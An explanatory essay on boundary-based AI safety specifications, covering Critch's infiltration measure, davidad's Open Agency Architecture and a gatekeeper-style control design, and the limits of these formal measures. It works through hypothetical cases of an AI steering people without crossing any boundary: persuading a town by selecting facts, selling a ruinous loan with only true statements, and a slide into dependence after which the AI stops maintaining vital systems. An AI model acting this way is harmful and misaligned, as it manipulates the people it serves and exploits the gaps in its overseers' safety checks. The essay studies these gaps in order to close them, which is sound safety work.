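# Harms that violate no formal boundary: persuasion, shared resources, consented damage and slow structural change

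## What a boundary-respecting AI is meant to do

A boundary-respecting AI keeps to fixed limits on how it may affect people, whatever else it does. The limits concern boundaries, which are the layers that approximately separate the inside of a living system from the rest of the world, such as the skin, the senses and the walls of a home. The AI would need to know where each person's boundaries are and stay outside them unless that person lets it in, but it would not need to know everything people value. A safety rule that limits what may cross the boundaries of people or other protected agents is called a boundary specification. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing disasters, took up the idea in the early 2020s as a more modest goal than teaching a machine all of human morality.

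This modest aim leaves many harms uncovered. An AI might talk people into things, use up a resource that nobody owns, sell people something that ruins them, or help shift power through a series of lawful steps, arguably without crossing any boundary.

### Why not simply satisfy preferences

The older ambition is to have an AI learn what people want and then bring it about. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), by David Dalrymple (known as davidad), begins with the problem that value is fragile and hard to specify. If a written description of human values is slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser can score very well on it while serving badly the people whose values it describes. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field that uses davidad's list as a frame, matches 24 research agendas to this problem and only six to the problem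 of building an AI that accepts correction.

People's preferences also change, partly through interaction, including with technology that adapts to them. Kanwal and Tran point out in *Constructive Alignment* that most alignment research nevertheless treats preferences as fixed targets. An AI told to satisfy people's preferences could therefore sometimes do so more easily by changing them. It is hard to say which changes would be cheating, because nobody has a rule for when preferences should change that is comparable to the rules for beliefs, such as Bayes' theorem. We could only ask people which rule they would choose given their present preferences.

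In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a boundary as a membrane in a generalised sense, a layer of some kind of stuff that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the digital firewall around a local network, and a national border. Critch does not count every constraint or social norm as a boundary, because the separation has to be more than the subjective judgement of the system it encloses. A cell membrane exists whatever anyone thinks about it, so it meets this condition more easily than a national border, which depends a great deal on what the neighbours will accept.

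Critch treats boundaries as more basic than preferences, mainly because outsiders can often see them. In principle, an observer can find a boundary by measuring the mutual information between its two sides, which is the number of bits that knowing one side gives about the other. Preferences usually sit inside a boundary, and an observer has to infer them from behaviour. Two people who disagree about what a cat wants can still agree about where its body ends. The difference is one of degree, since people can say what they want and a programmer can sometimes read a program's goals in its code, but it still suggests that boundaries are easier to specify to a machine.

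A second reason comes from game theory. Standard accounts of bargaining, such as John Nash's, need a disagreement point, which is the payoff each side gets if the talks fail. The usual axioms of utility theory do not supply one, because they fix a person's utility function *u* only up to a change of scale and starting point (*au* + *b*, with *a* > 0, works equally well), so no outcome naturally counts as zero. In real life, the payoff from walking away can also change during the talks. If one party makes a threat, the other may call the police instead of going home. Critch suggests that boundaries can provide the disagreement point, because a person with a safe home to return to has a stable fallback from which to bargain. On this view, boundaries help make it possible to define a fair deal between two parties before anyone has compared their wishes.

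### The Open Agency Architecture

davidad gave the idea a place in a full engineering plan. In December 2022 davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, sketched a design that separates three jobs: modelling the world, planning, and acting.

People, with help from AI tools, first build a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, with many levels from quantum chemistry up to everyday objects. A team of humans has to understand the model about as well as scientists understand existing science. The model includes a range of possible sets of probabilities rather than a single set, and any guarantee has to hold for the worst case in that range. People then write the specification in the same formal language. It describes the absence of a catastrophe rather than a good world, plus perhaps a handful of limited tasks such as supplying clean water.

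The very capable AI starts work only after that, inside a sealed computing environment. It searches for a plan, together with a mathematical certificate that the plan satisfies the specification with high probability. A separate, formally verified program checks the certificate, and a plan without a valid one never leaves the environment. Humans have to understand the model and the specification, but not the plan, which may be hopelessly complicated. davidad is betting that requirements are vastly simpler than the plans that meet them.

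Other provisions in davidad's list are meant to keep the AI's plans small. The AI gets no extra credit for raising its probability of success above a reasonable level, 98% in his example, because an AI that always gains from a little more certainty also gains from a little more power. A timer shuts the system down after a set period. Plans lose points for pushing the world away from the course it would have taken with no powerful AI acting in it. The world model is meant to treat human decisions as deeply uncertain, so that the surest way for the AI to avoid disturbing people's lives is to leave them alone.

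The AI may hand over only plans that solve bounded tasks over a finite time and verifiably meet a specification of safety criteria, one of which is that the plans do not violate the natural boundaries of humans. This does not require the AI to care about anybody, but it does require a definition of "violate" that a machine can check, and davidad looked to Critch for one. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* supplies a formal definition, with a measure in bits of the influence that gets inside a boundary without passing through perception.

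### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

All this is useful only if people can write a short, understandable list of things an AI must not do or bring about, such that keeping to the list makes it very likely that humanity survives. davidad calls this conjecture the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions).

The original wording is more exact. It posits a set of features of any finite course of events in the world model, each with a value between minus infinity and zero. Zero is a clean record, and lower values are worse. The hypothesis is that people can understand these features, that values near zero across the whole set imply a high probability of existential safety, and that technology within the reach of science can very probably keep them there. davidad places the property he is looking for, *Q*, in a chain of implications:

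all principles that humanity would endorse on ideal reflection ⇒ *Q* ⇒ do not kill everyone

Anything that satisfies the left-hand side also satisfies *Q*, and anything that satisfies *Q* at least leaves humanity alive. The moral gap between the two ends is enormous, and the hope is that something natural and compact, probably to do with boundaries, sits strictly inside it. In one of davidad's illustrations, a person who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert will not damage anyone's hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels.

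The analogy also shows how modest the hypothesis is, since a concert at 75 decibels may still be dreadful. An AI that met the specification might do nothing about cancer, for example, because a tumour grows inside the patient's own boundary and removing it means crossing that boundary. It could help to prevent violence and pandemics, which cross boundaries from outside. The arrangement is also meant to be temporary, and davidad wants it to give people time, possibly some decades, to work on the harder problem of an AI that shares their values. He concedes that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify and will take a lot of effort. He judges the hypothesis plausible and expects that, if it is false, the failure will show before anyone deploys the system.

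### Relatives of the idea

Proposals to limit an AI's tasks came before proposals to limit which boundaries it may cross. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals, but could be a large collection of services. A definition on the forum LessWrong says that each service delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. davidad's architecture shares its name and much of its spirit with Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which recommends "open agencies" over opaque, unitary agents. But these bounds don't ensure that a service is harmless. A blackmail service can meet them as easily as a translation service can, so ruling it out requires a separate rule about how people may be treated. Drexler did not claim that services would be harmless, and expected "enormous scope" for AI systems that please the people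 they harm.

The closest philosophical counterpart is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which treats rights as moral boundaries around persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that these rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do rather than set goals for anyone to promote. If the only way to stop a murderer from killing three people is to kill a fourth, innocent person, Nozick's constraint still forbids it. People can consent to having their own boundaries crossed, though, as a boxer does by agreeing to a match.

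An AI that minimised the total number of boundary violations would be doing something Nozick rejects, since it might commit one violation to prevent three. davidad's proposal leans both ways. The features in the hypothesis describe what happens in the world, whoever causes it, yet for an initial period after deployment the system would answer only for the difference its own actions make. (His separate idea of a night-watchman AI, which would defend everyone's boundaries, leans further towards treating them as a goal.)

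### How much the proponents claim

The strongest supporters of this approach do not think it covers everything. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* is a February 2024 exchange between davidad and Chris Lakin, who had collected and promoted much of the work on boundaries. Lakin proposed that locating the important boundaries in the world and protecting them would deliver a lot of what "safety" means in AI safety, but not all of it. He thought clean water and clean air, for instance, would probably need their own specifications, along with a "tractably small set" of other requirements. davidad agreed.

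He also wanted to use boundaries to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He acknowledged that a surgeon has to cut through a patient's skin to remove a tumour, and that an AI that protected skin too strictly would prevent the operation. He thought there must be protocols by which people open their own boundaries, though he did not yet know how to formulate them mathematically.

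So the concession about coverage was there from early on. The word "small" is important. The hypothesis can survive the addition of a few requirements that are easy to list, but if every gap needs its own theory of what people value, the approach is back at the problem it was meant to avoid.

### What became of the programme

For a while, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) seemed likely to try this. It made davidad director of a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Lakin described in 2024 as having about £50 million over three years. The programme's original thesis was that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and that showing this would build agreement to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

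In 2025 ARIA cancelled the phase of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have funded a dedicated machine-learning team. In a November interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), davidad explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. In spring 2026 ARIA (2026) reported that davidad had handed over to Nora Ammann after almost three years in charge; according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, he stayed on as technical advisor.

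The revised thesis of May 2026, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into open-source tools for formal modelling and proof. It also judges timely international consensus on gatekeepers to be less likely than before, and turns to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Human boundaries do not appear in the new thesis at all. (davidad's leading candidate for a first demonstration, in the 2025 interview, was a formally verified firewall, which is at least on Critch's list.)

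The programme stopped being a test of the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, but neither the speed of AI progress nor the politics of gatekeepers counts against the hypothesis itself. Ammann asks whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the channels through which people keep them roughly in line with people's interests, a question that a boundary rule leaves open.

### Four cases

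Suppose somebody builds the kind of AI davidad had in mind, and it never violates its boundary specification.

An AI assigned to win a town's approval for a new data centre exchanges messages with every resident for a month, choosing the true facts and the tone most likely to persuade each one. The plan passes easily, and many of the residents who opposed it in spring can no longer say why they did.

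Several thousand farms in one valley let AI systems run their irrigation, and each system pumps only from wells on its own farm. Twelve years later the aquifer under the valley is empty, and the town at the far end has no water.

A man reads an accurate warning that an AI-designed game is habit-forming, ticks the box and starts to play. Two years later he renews his subscription, even though he has lost his job and most of his savings.

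Companies and ministries could, one by one, sign ordinary contracts that hand their work to AI, until nobody is left who can run the power grid or the food supply without it. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* described a version in which the AI then stops maintaining these systems, and people die although it has not touched any of them.

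## What the formal definition counts and what it leaves out

Critch's definition uses prediction to test whether something has crossed a person's boundary. Suppose an observer knows everything about a person's inner state and everything now reaching the person's senses. If outside influence arrives only through the senses, learning about the rest of the world won't help the observer predict what the person thinks or does next. If it does help, some influence has entered by another route. Critch calls the improvement in prediction "infiltration" and measures it in bits.

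### From the state of the world to a number

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* starts from the complete state of the world at one moment, with no detail left out. The world moves from one state to the next in discrete steps, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one, which makes it a Markov chain. Critch splits each state into four parts that cover everything and overlap nowhere:

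- *V*, the viscera, is the inside of the system. For a person it includes thoughts and memories as well as organs.
- *A*, the active boundary, consists of the features of the boundary that the inside mostly controls, such as speech and movement.
- *P*, the passive boundary, consists of the features that the outside mostly controls, such as the light falling on the retina.
- *E*, the environment, is everything else, including all other people.

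With a perfect boundary, the environment at one step affects the person's inside and actions at the next step only through *P*, and the inside affects the environment only through *A*. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others like this a Markov blanket. Real bodies don't have perfect boundaries (an X-ray can change a person's insides without the person perceiving anything), so Critch requires only an approximate blanket and measures how far it is from a perfect one.

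The measure is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing gives about another to somebody who already knows some third thing. This morning's weather forecast carries a lot of information about whether the street is wet, but almost none for someone who is already looking at the street. With *H* for uncertainty in bits, the definition is

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

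which is the uncertainty about *X* that remains when *Z* is known, minus what remains when *Y* is known as well. Infiltration puts the four parts of the world into this expression:

Infil = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

At each step *t*, the observer already knows the person's inside, actions and perceptions. The formula measures how many more bits the environment gives about the person's inside and actions one step later. "Agg" stands for some way of combining the steps into one figure, and Critch suggests an average, a discounted average or a maximum. A matching formula for exfiltration, which is about privacy, measures leaks from the inside to the world that bypass the person's actions, as when a scanner reads someone's mind.

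### One bit of belief, by two routes

An adviser flips a fair coin to decide which of two things a listener will come to believe. The listener cannot guess the result.

In the first case, the adviser states the chosen belief aloud, and the listener always adopts what she hears. Once she hears the words, they are part of *P*, so an observer who knows *P* can predict her next belief with certainty. The observer's uncertainty is already 0 bits, and learning about the environment, including the coin, cannot reduce it. Infiltration is therefore 0.

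In the second case, a device writes the chosen belief straight into her brain, and nothing reaches her senses. An observer who knows only *V*, *A* and *P* considers the two beliefs equally likely, so the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing how the coin landed removes that uncertainty, so infiltration at that step is 1 bit.

The adviser controls one full bit of the listener's belief in both cases. The scores differ only because the formula conditions on *P*. Critch has a good reason to include *P*. Without it, the spoken case would score 1 bit too, but every road sign and conversation would also count as infiltration. As a result, anything that arrives through the senses scores 0, however carefully somebody has chosen it. A more sceptical listener would give the adviser less control, but infiltration would stay at 0 as long as the adviser's words came in through her ears. The AI that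 spends a month persuading a town to accept a data centre also scores 0.

The example works only if the coin is unpredictable. If the device always wrote the same belief, an observer could predict the result without looking at the environment, and infiltration would be 0 bits even though the device had rewritten part of a mind. The measure also fails if the adviser reads the result aloud at the moment the device writes it. The listener's perceptions then contain a copy of the coin flip, so the environment adds nothing to them and infiltration falls from 1 bit to 0, even though the device would have given her the same belief if she had heard nothing.

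This is a known weakness of the measure. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) show that conditional mutual information can be zero even where one variable strongly drives another, if the condition includes something that the driver copies. They propose cutting the causal link, giving the effect random values with the same frequencies as before, and measuring how far the probabilities in the whole system shift. For the device that writes while the adviser speaks, this gives the right answer, 1 bit. It still gives 0 for the device that always writes the same thing, because replacing a constant with the same constant changes nothing. Catching that case would require measuring the link's capacity, the most information it could carry under any pattern of use, which is 1 bit whatever the adviser does with the device. Janzing and colleagues decided against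 capacity for their own purposes, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data, but a safety rule may have to cover rare inputs anyway.

Conditioning can also raise the number. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, point out that conditioning on something does not subtract its influence. They use the "exclusive or" operation, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In the terms of the adviser example, suppose a listener hears "yes" or "no" at random, and a device flips its own coin to decide whether to reverse the word before it becomes a belief. The coin alone gives 0 bits about what she will believe, but combined with what she heard, it gives a full bit. James and colleagues argue that this bit comes from both sources jointly, so it is a mistake to describe it as information flowing from one of them. They are criticizing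 transfer entropy, a widely used measure built the same way as infiltration, so the criticism also applies here: a bit of infiltration is not an amount of something that has passed into a person's head. For a safety rule, though, the example supports conditioning, because a measure based on the coin alone would miss a machine that scrambles what people hear.

### Where the other harms fall out

The environment appears in the formula only as a source of things that might get into *V* or *A*. No term describes how the environment itself changes. An aquifer lies in *E*, outside everybody's viscera, so the formula still gives 0 bits if the irrigation systems from the earlier example empty it. The effects on the town don't count either, because they arrive through the ordinary channel. People learn about the shortage by turning on a tap, and they go thirsty because less water reaches their mouths.

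The same gap applies to anything else a person cares about outside their own body. In the discussion of Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), one commenter imagined that a man called Steve has an enemy. The enemy creates minds whose fate would matter to Steve and hurts them, but never tells him, so nothing inside Steve changes.

Critch's wider account of living systems comes closer than his formula to covering harms that violate no formal boundary. Besides the rule for how an organism decides, he defines a "situation rule" for how its surroundings and perceptions develop, and he adds that the organism survives only while its environment stays hospitable enough. He treats this as a way to define a niche. It could be a starting point for protecting an aquifer, but an AI could still ruin the niche while keeping infiltration at zero.

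The formula also has no term for consent. A surgeon changes the inside of a patient's body without going through the patient's perceptions, so an operation normally produces positive infiltration whether or not the patient signed a consent form. The man who lost his savings to a game scores 0 because everything reached him through his eyes, and he would still score 0 if nobody had shown him the warning.

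In prose, Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. His example is a pair of paramecia, single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey, which open their membranes to exchange DNA. This crossing is not a violation, because each one opens through its own decision process, which keeps working throughout. Expressing this distinction mathematically is the problem of consent protocols, which davidad had not solved. The closest thing to consent in the formula is predictability. If a patient's decision fixes exactly what the surgeon will do, the environment adds less information and infiltration falls. Infiltration falls in the same way when a mugger's victim can see the blow coming.

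The choice of "Agg" also hides harm that builds up over many steps. Suppose an AI leaks 0.001 bits into a person at every step for 10,000 steps. The total is 10 bits, enough to select one possibility out of 1,024, but the average and the maximum are both 0.001 bits, so the AI would pass a specification with a limit of 0.01 on either measure. The average would also be 0.001 bits if the AI made a single 10-bit intrusion in 10,000 otherwise clean steps. The maximum would catch that intrusion, but it gives a steady leak the same score after one step as after 10,000. A discounted average is worse for late intrusions. With a discount of 1% per step, a 10-bit intrusion at step 1,000 adds about four millionths of a bit to the score.

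People's boundaries leak all the time even without an AI, so any fixed cap on the total leakage across the steps will eventually be used up. The total may also overstate the lasting effect, because later leaks can overwrite earlier ones. Someone would have to decide how much leakage is normal and how much of the rest to attribute to the AI, and infiltration doesn't separate the AI's contribution from that of everything else in *E*.

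Whether a remark counts as infiltration also depends on how long a time step lasts. If a step lasts a fraction of a second, a remark reaches the ears in one step and changes the mind in the next, so infiltration is 0. If a step lasts a day, the same remark made at noon counts as infiltration, because it affects tomorrow's beliefs without being part of this morning's perceptions. Critch leaves the length of a step for later work. davidad considers a single clock for the whole world "clearly inadequate" and would rather record only which events can causally precede which others.

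### Can the blanket follow a person who moves?

All of this assumes that somebody can identify *V*, *A* and *P*. In the standard definition, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables in a model, but people move. Suppose each variable describes one small region of space at one moment, and a cyclist will turn left or right depending on a traffic light. No fixed set of regions contains the whole cyclist and nothing else. If the set includes both streets, it also includes a lot of empty air, and if it includes only the regions where she is certain to be, it leaves her out once she turns.

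Defenders of Markov blankets reply that the variables need not be places. "The temperature at the surface of her skin" is a valid variable wherever her skin happens to be. Critch's parts are likewise features of the world's state, and he doesn't require them to match separate regions of space. The reply seems right, but it only works if there is already a way to distinguish her from her surroundings. Beck and Ramstead (2025) try to provide one in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. Their algorithm labels each small element of a system as inside, boundary or environment and lets the labels change over time, so that an object can travel or exchange matter with its surroundings. It correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse and a simulated cell, which is encouraging, though both are much simpler than a person in a city.

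A more recent experiment in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) gave less encouraging results. Pearson simulated a chemical system in which spots grow, divide, compete and die, and measured whether a spot's boundary makes its inside statistically independent of its outside. Conditioning on the flow of chemicals across the boundary made the dependence 73% stronger. The flow depends on both sides, so fixing it adds dependence between them, much as in the reversed-word example. Conditioning on the concentrations at the boundary removed only 19% of the dependence. A band of surroundings about as thick as the spot's radius did separate the inside from what lay beyond the band, but similar bands also worked around disks that Pearson placed where there was no spot.

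Pearson compared the two sides at a single instant, while infiltration is measured from one step to the next, so the failure doesn't directly carry over. The empty disks are a bigger problem for an AI that is supposed to discover whom to protect. If a patch of background also has a blanket, the AI needs something other than the blanket to recognize that a person is there.

### davidad's prediction-error test

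In a comment under Lakin's post, davidad placed the boundary in an abstract causal model, which sits above the detailed physical one, rather than in physical space. The abstract model contains people with senses, mental states and actions, and leaves out most of the physics. In his account, an act pierces a boundary if it makes this model's predictions worse than they otherwise would have been.

The test compares two models that use the same variables. In the first, outside influence reaches a person only through perception. The second is the best available model that allows causal arrows to cross the boundary anywhere. If the second better predicts what happens in the detailed physical model, the difference is the accuracy lost by assuming that the boundary holds. The AI's act counts as piercing the boundary if this loss is greater with the act than without it.

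The verdicts don't change for the adviser and the coin. When the device writes the belief, the model with the boundary does no better than guessing, while the rival is right every time. When the adviser speaks, both models do equally well. This agreement is expected, because Critch had already linked infiltration to what he called description error, which is how badly a decision rule that leaves out the environment describes what a person does. One measure he suggested for this error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from using the wrong probabilities. By that measure, the smallest error any such rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration at that step.

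davidad adds a comparison with the world in which the AI did not act, which accounts for ordinary background leakage, and an appeal to what is typical for human beings. The abstract model has "operating conditions", and an input can fall outside them even when it comes in through the eyes or ears. davidad's examples are a sound loud enough to damage someone and certain superstimuli, which are signals far stronger than anything people normally meet. Critch's formula would give the superstimulus a 0.

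A commenter had put seven test cases to Lakin, and davidad answered them all:

| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to someone and distracting them | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the usual flow of information through the senses |
| Destroying all their food sources without touching them | Almost surely not | Food and water need goals of their own |
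| Keeping back a cure from someone who is dying | Definitely not | Leaving out a good deed has no counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | People can typically walk out to nearby streets |
| Giving them food they would have bought anyway | Probably not | They keep the usual control over whether to accept it |
| Offering a bad trade they will accept because of an advertisement they just saw | Definitely not | The offer uses tendencies that the person making it did not corrupt |
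| Showing them that advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the effect fits typical human interaction |

The food and the concrete both change only a person's surroundings, and both can kill. The concrete counts because the abstract model includes people's ability to move around, while the food doesn't because the model apparently leaves out their ability to find a meal. If someone added that ability to the model, the food would count too. The result would then depend on the modeller's view of what belongs to a normal human life, which is closer to a value judgement than the original idea was meant to need.

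The comparison with the world as it would have been also misses some harms. davidad notes that if the person is effectively imprisoned already, pouring more concrete creates no additional prediction error. A harm in place before the AI acts becomes part of the baseline, so the definition does not count making it harder to undo.

The new test improves on the old formula in one respect. In another comment in the discussion, someone asks whether a virus violates a cell's boundary, given that cells often let viruses in, and how this differs from taking in nutrients. The commenter could not explain the difference without appealing to the cell's preferences. Prediction error may explain it. A cell that has absorbed sugar still behaves as a model of a healthy cell predicts, while a cell that has started making viruses does not. Similarly, the test could detect a message that a person takes in through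 normal channels but that leaves them in a state no ordinary model of human psychology describes.

The formal definition doesn't count a message as a violation if it influences people in ways they have always been easy to influence. The clearest case is the bad trade, where an AI violates no boundary if it waits for somebody else's advertisement to take effect before making its offer. Davidad was unsure whether showing the advertisement would be a violation. An unprecedented superstimulus would be, but he thought the precedented patterns in advertising were "already pretty bad", and he called this a weak point of the concept. He wanted further criteria against psychological harm, including harm from superhuman persuasion, and went as far as suggesting that autonomous superhuman systems be forbidden to communicate with people at all.

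The test has this flaw because its standard is a model of typical people. A good model has to predict how people respond to advertising, flattery and sales talk, because typical people encounter all of these. The better the model predicts people's weaknesses, the less prediction error an AI causes by exploiting those weaknesses.

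## How permitted speech can steer a person, and what makes it manipulation

An AI that is allowed to talk to people can steer them without lying, even if they aren't gullible. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a precise economic model of how much a speaker can influence a perfectly rational listener only by choosing which evidence to produce, even when the listener knows exactly why the speaker chose it.

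### A judge who reasons perfectly

Their example is a prosecutor and a judge who both start out believing there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate (which forensic tests to order, whom to subpoena), but he must by law report the full result honestly.

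Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor can double that by choosing a less accurate test. His best choice always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and gives the same result for an innocent one with probability 3/7. When the judge sees "guilty", Bayes' theorem tells her that the probability of guilt is

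(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

which is just enough to convict. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the two verdicts look equally good to her. If she didn't, the prosecutor could make the test very slightly more accurate and lose almost nothing.) For 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty, the results are:

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
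|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

Half of the people she convicts are innocent, and she knows it.

The method works because an unfavourable result leaves the prosecutor no worse off. The judge already acquits at 0.3, so a result that lowers her estimate to 0 doesn't change her verdict, while one that raises it to 0.5 leads her to convict. Many listeners are in a similar position. A resident who is mildly against a data centre will vote no, just as she would if she were strongly against it, so a company loses little by commissioning a study that might go either way. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the model to lobbying groups that fund research and to sellers who offer free trials.

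The prosecutor's control is limited. A rational judge's estimates of the probability of guilt, averaged over all the results she might see, must equal the 0.3 she started with. Each conviction needs an estimate of at least 0.5, so she can convict at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the time. If she required 0.9, the prosecutor could win at most a third of the time. A more demanding listener is harder to steer, though even this stricter judge could convict slightly more people than are guilty.

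By her own standard, the judge is no worse off than she would be with no investigation, since she reaches 70 correct verdicts either way. The example therefore shows that someone can control a listener without harming her. The harm falls on the 30 innocent people who go to prison. (The judge does lose something in comparison with a fully revealing investigation, but the prosecutor never owed her one.)

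If an AI took the prosecutor's place, Critch's measure of infiltration into the judge would be 0 bits, because the report reaches her through her eyes and ears. davidad's prediction-error test wouldn't detect anything either, since a judge who follows Bayes' theorem is about as predictable as a person can be. A specification that counted every boundary crossing the AI's actions led to, including those carried out by other people, might detect the wrongful imprisonments. But if the persuasion led only to a signature, there would be no boundary crossing to count.

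The model assumes that the prosecutor can't hide a result once he has it. A salesman usually can, but a perfectly rational customer would treat his silence about the price as a bad sign. So selling by leaving things out depends partly on customers not drawing that conclusion.

### Three true facts about a loan

A woman needs to borrow €5,000. Her bank would lend it to her over three years at €155 a month, or €5,580 in total. An AI sells her a seven-year loan at €95 a month, or €7,980 in total. It tells her that the monthly payment is €60 lower than the bank's, that the interest rate is fixed and that the money will arrive today. All three facts are true and relevant. The contract gives the total, but the AI never mentions it, and she would have gone to her bank if she had compared the two totals.

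Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is usually defined as persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, but philosophers disagree about what that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main accounts.

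If "bypassing" a person's reasoning means avoiding it altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then the AI didn't manipulate the borrower, because she thought about everything it told her. But by that definition, guilt trips and nagging aren't manipulation either. If it means using any influence that isn't rational, then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview both count as manipulation. Neither definition helps much with the loan, because each fact the AI gave was a good reason and the problem was which facts it chose.

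Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is hidden influence. They imagine someone who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight and agrees that she shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Her friends post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she decides to stay sober. On this account, the friends have manipulated her because they secretly shaped her decision to suit their own plan, even though the articles are true and she is glad of the decision. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of her until she gives in haven't manipulated her, since she knows what they are doing and can take it into account.

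On this view, whether the AI manipulates the borrower depends on who she thinks she is talking to. If the AI introduces itself as the lender's sales assistant, she can expect it to leave out the bad news. If it is the assistant she uses for everything, and the lender secretly pays its owner a commission, the same three sentences are manipulation. A checker reading only the transcript couldn't tell which case it was, because it would also need to know what she assumed about the AI's aims and whether that assumption was reasonable. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines manipulation by AI as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

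In the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, a manipulator instead induces a faulty mental state. That can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters less. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to all influence that works by getting people to make a mistake. He explains nagging this way, as getting someone to make the mistake of giving in against their better judgement. The loan example looks like manipulation on this account even if the AI is openly a salesman, because the AI has drawn the borrower's attention to the monthly payment and away from the total. The friends with the articles don't seem to be manipulating her, since they gave her accurate beliefs about something she cares about. So either account can count a selection of true facts as manipulation when the other does not.

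Noggle's account seems closer to what is wrong with the loan, but it is much harder to check, because someone has to decide how much attention the monthly payment deserved. If the borrower is short of cash this year and would default on €155 a month, then €60 a month may matter more to her than €2,400 over seven years. Deciding this takes knowledge of her circumstances and priorities, which a boundary specification was supposed to make unnecessary.

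### Checking the process and the outcome

Engineers have to test models before philosophers agree on what manipulation is. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair their decision-making. Rational persuasion can still have a harmful outcome. For example, someone might give a parent excellent reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

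Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, hold that manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the change is bad for the person. The loan's outcome harm is obvious, a cost of €2,400, but its process harm is harder to judge. Each of the AI's sentences is rational persuasion on its own, but together they exploit the common habit of judging a loan by its monthly payment. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice, and many conversations contain both.

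A developer can check the process by counting manipulative cues in a model's output before anyone has lost money, but that check alone probably isn't enough. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of cues doesn't consistently predict whether people change their minds, and the count might well miss what the model leaves out.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four criteria that a definition of manipulation might use and discusses how to measure each one.

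| Criterion | A possible test | The loan | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Can the AI raise its reward by changing the person's beliefs or behaviour? | Yes, if its training rewarded completed sales | A good maths tutor has this incentive too, and an AI may never act on it |
| Intent | Does the AI choose its actions for their effect on the person? | Probably, if it picks different facts for different borrowers | Researchers don't agree on what counts as planning in an AI |
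| Covertness | Does the person know how the AI is trying to influence her? | She may know that it is selling without noticing what it left out | People may say yes because somebody asked, and it is unclear how much they need to know |
| Harm | Would she have been better off if the AI had not acted? | Yes, if she would have gone to her bank | The answer depends on the alternative and on what counts as better |

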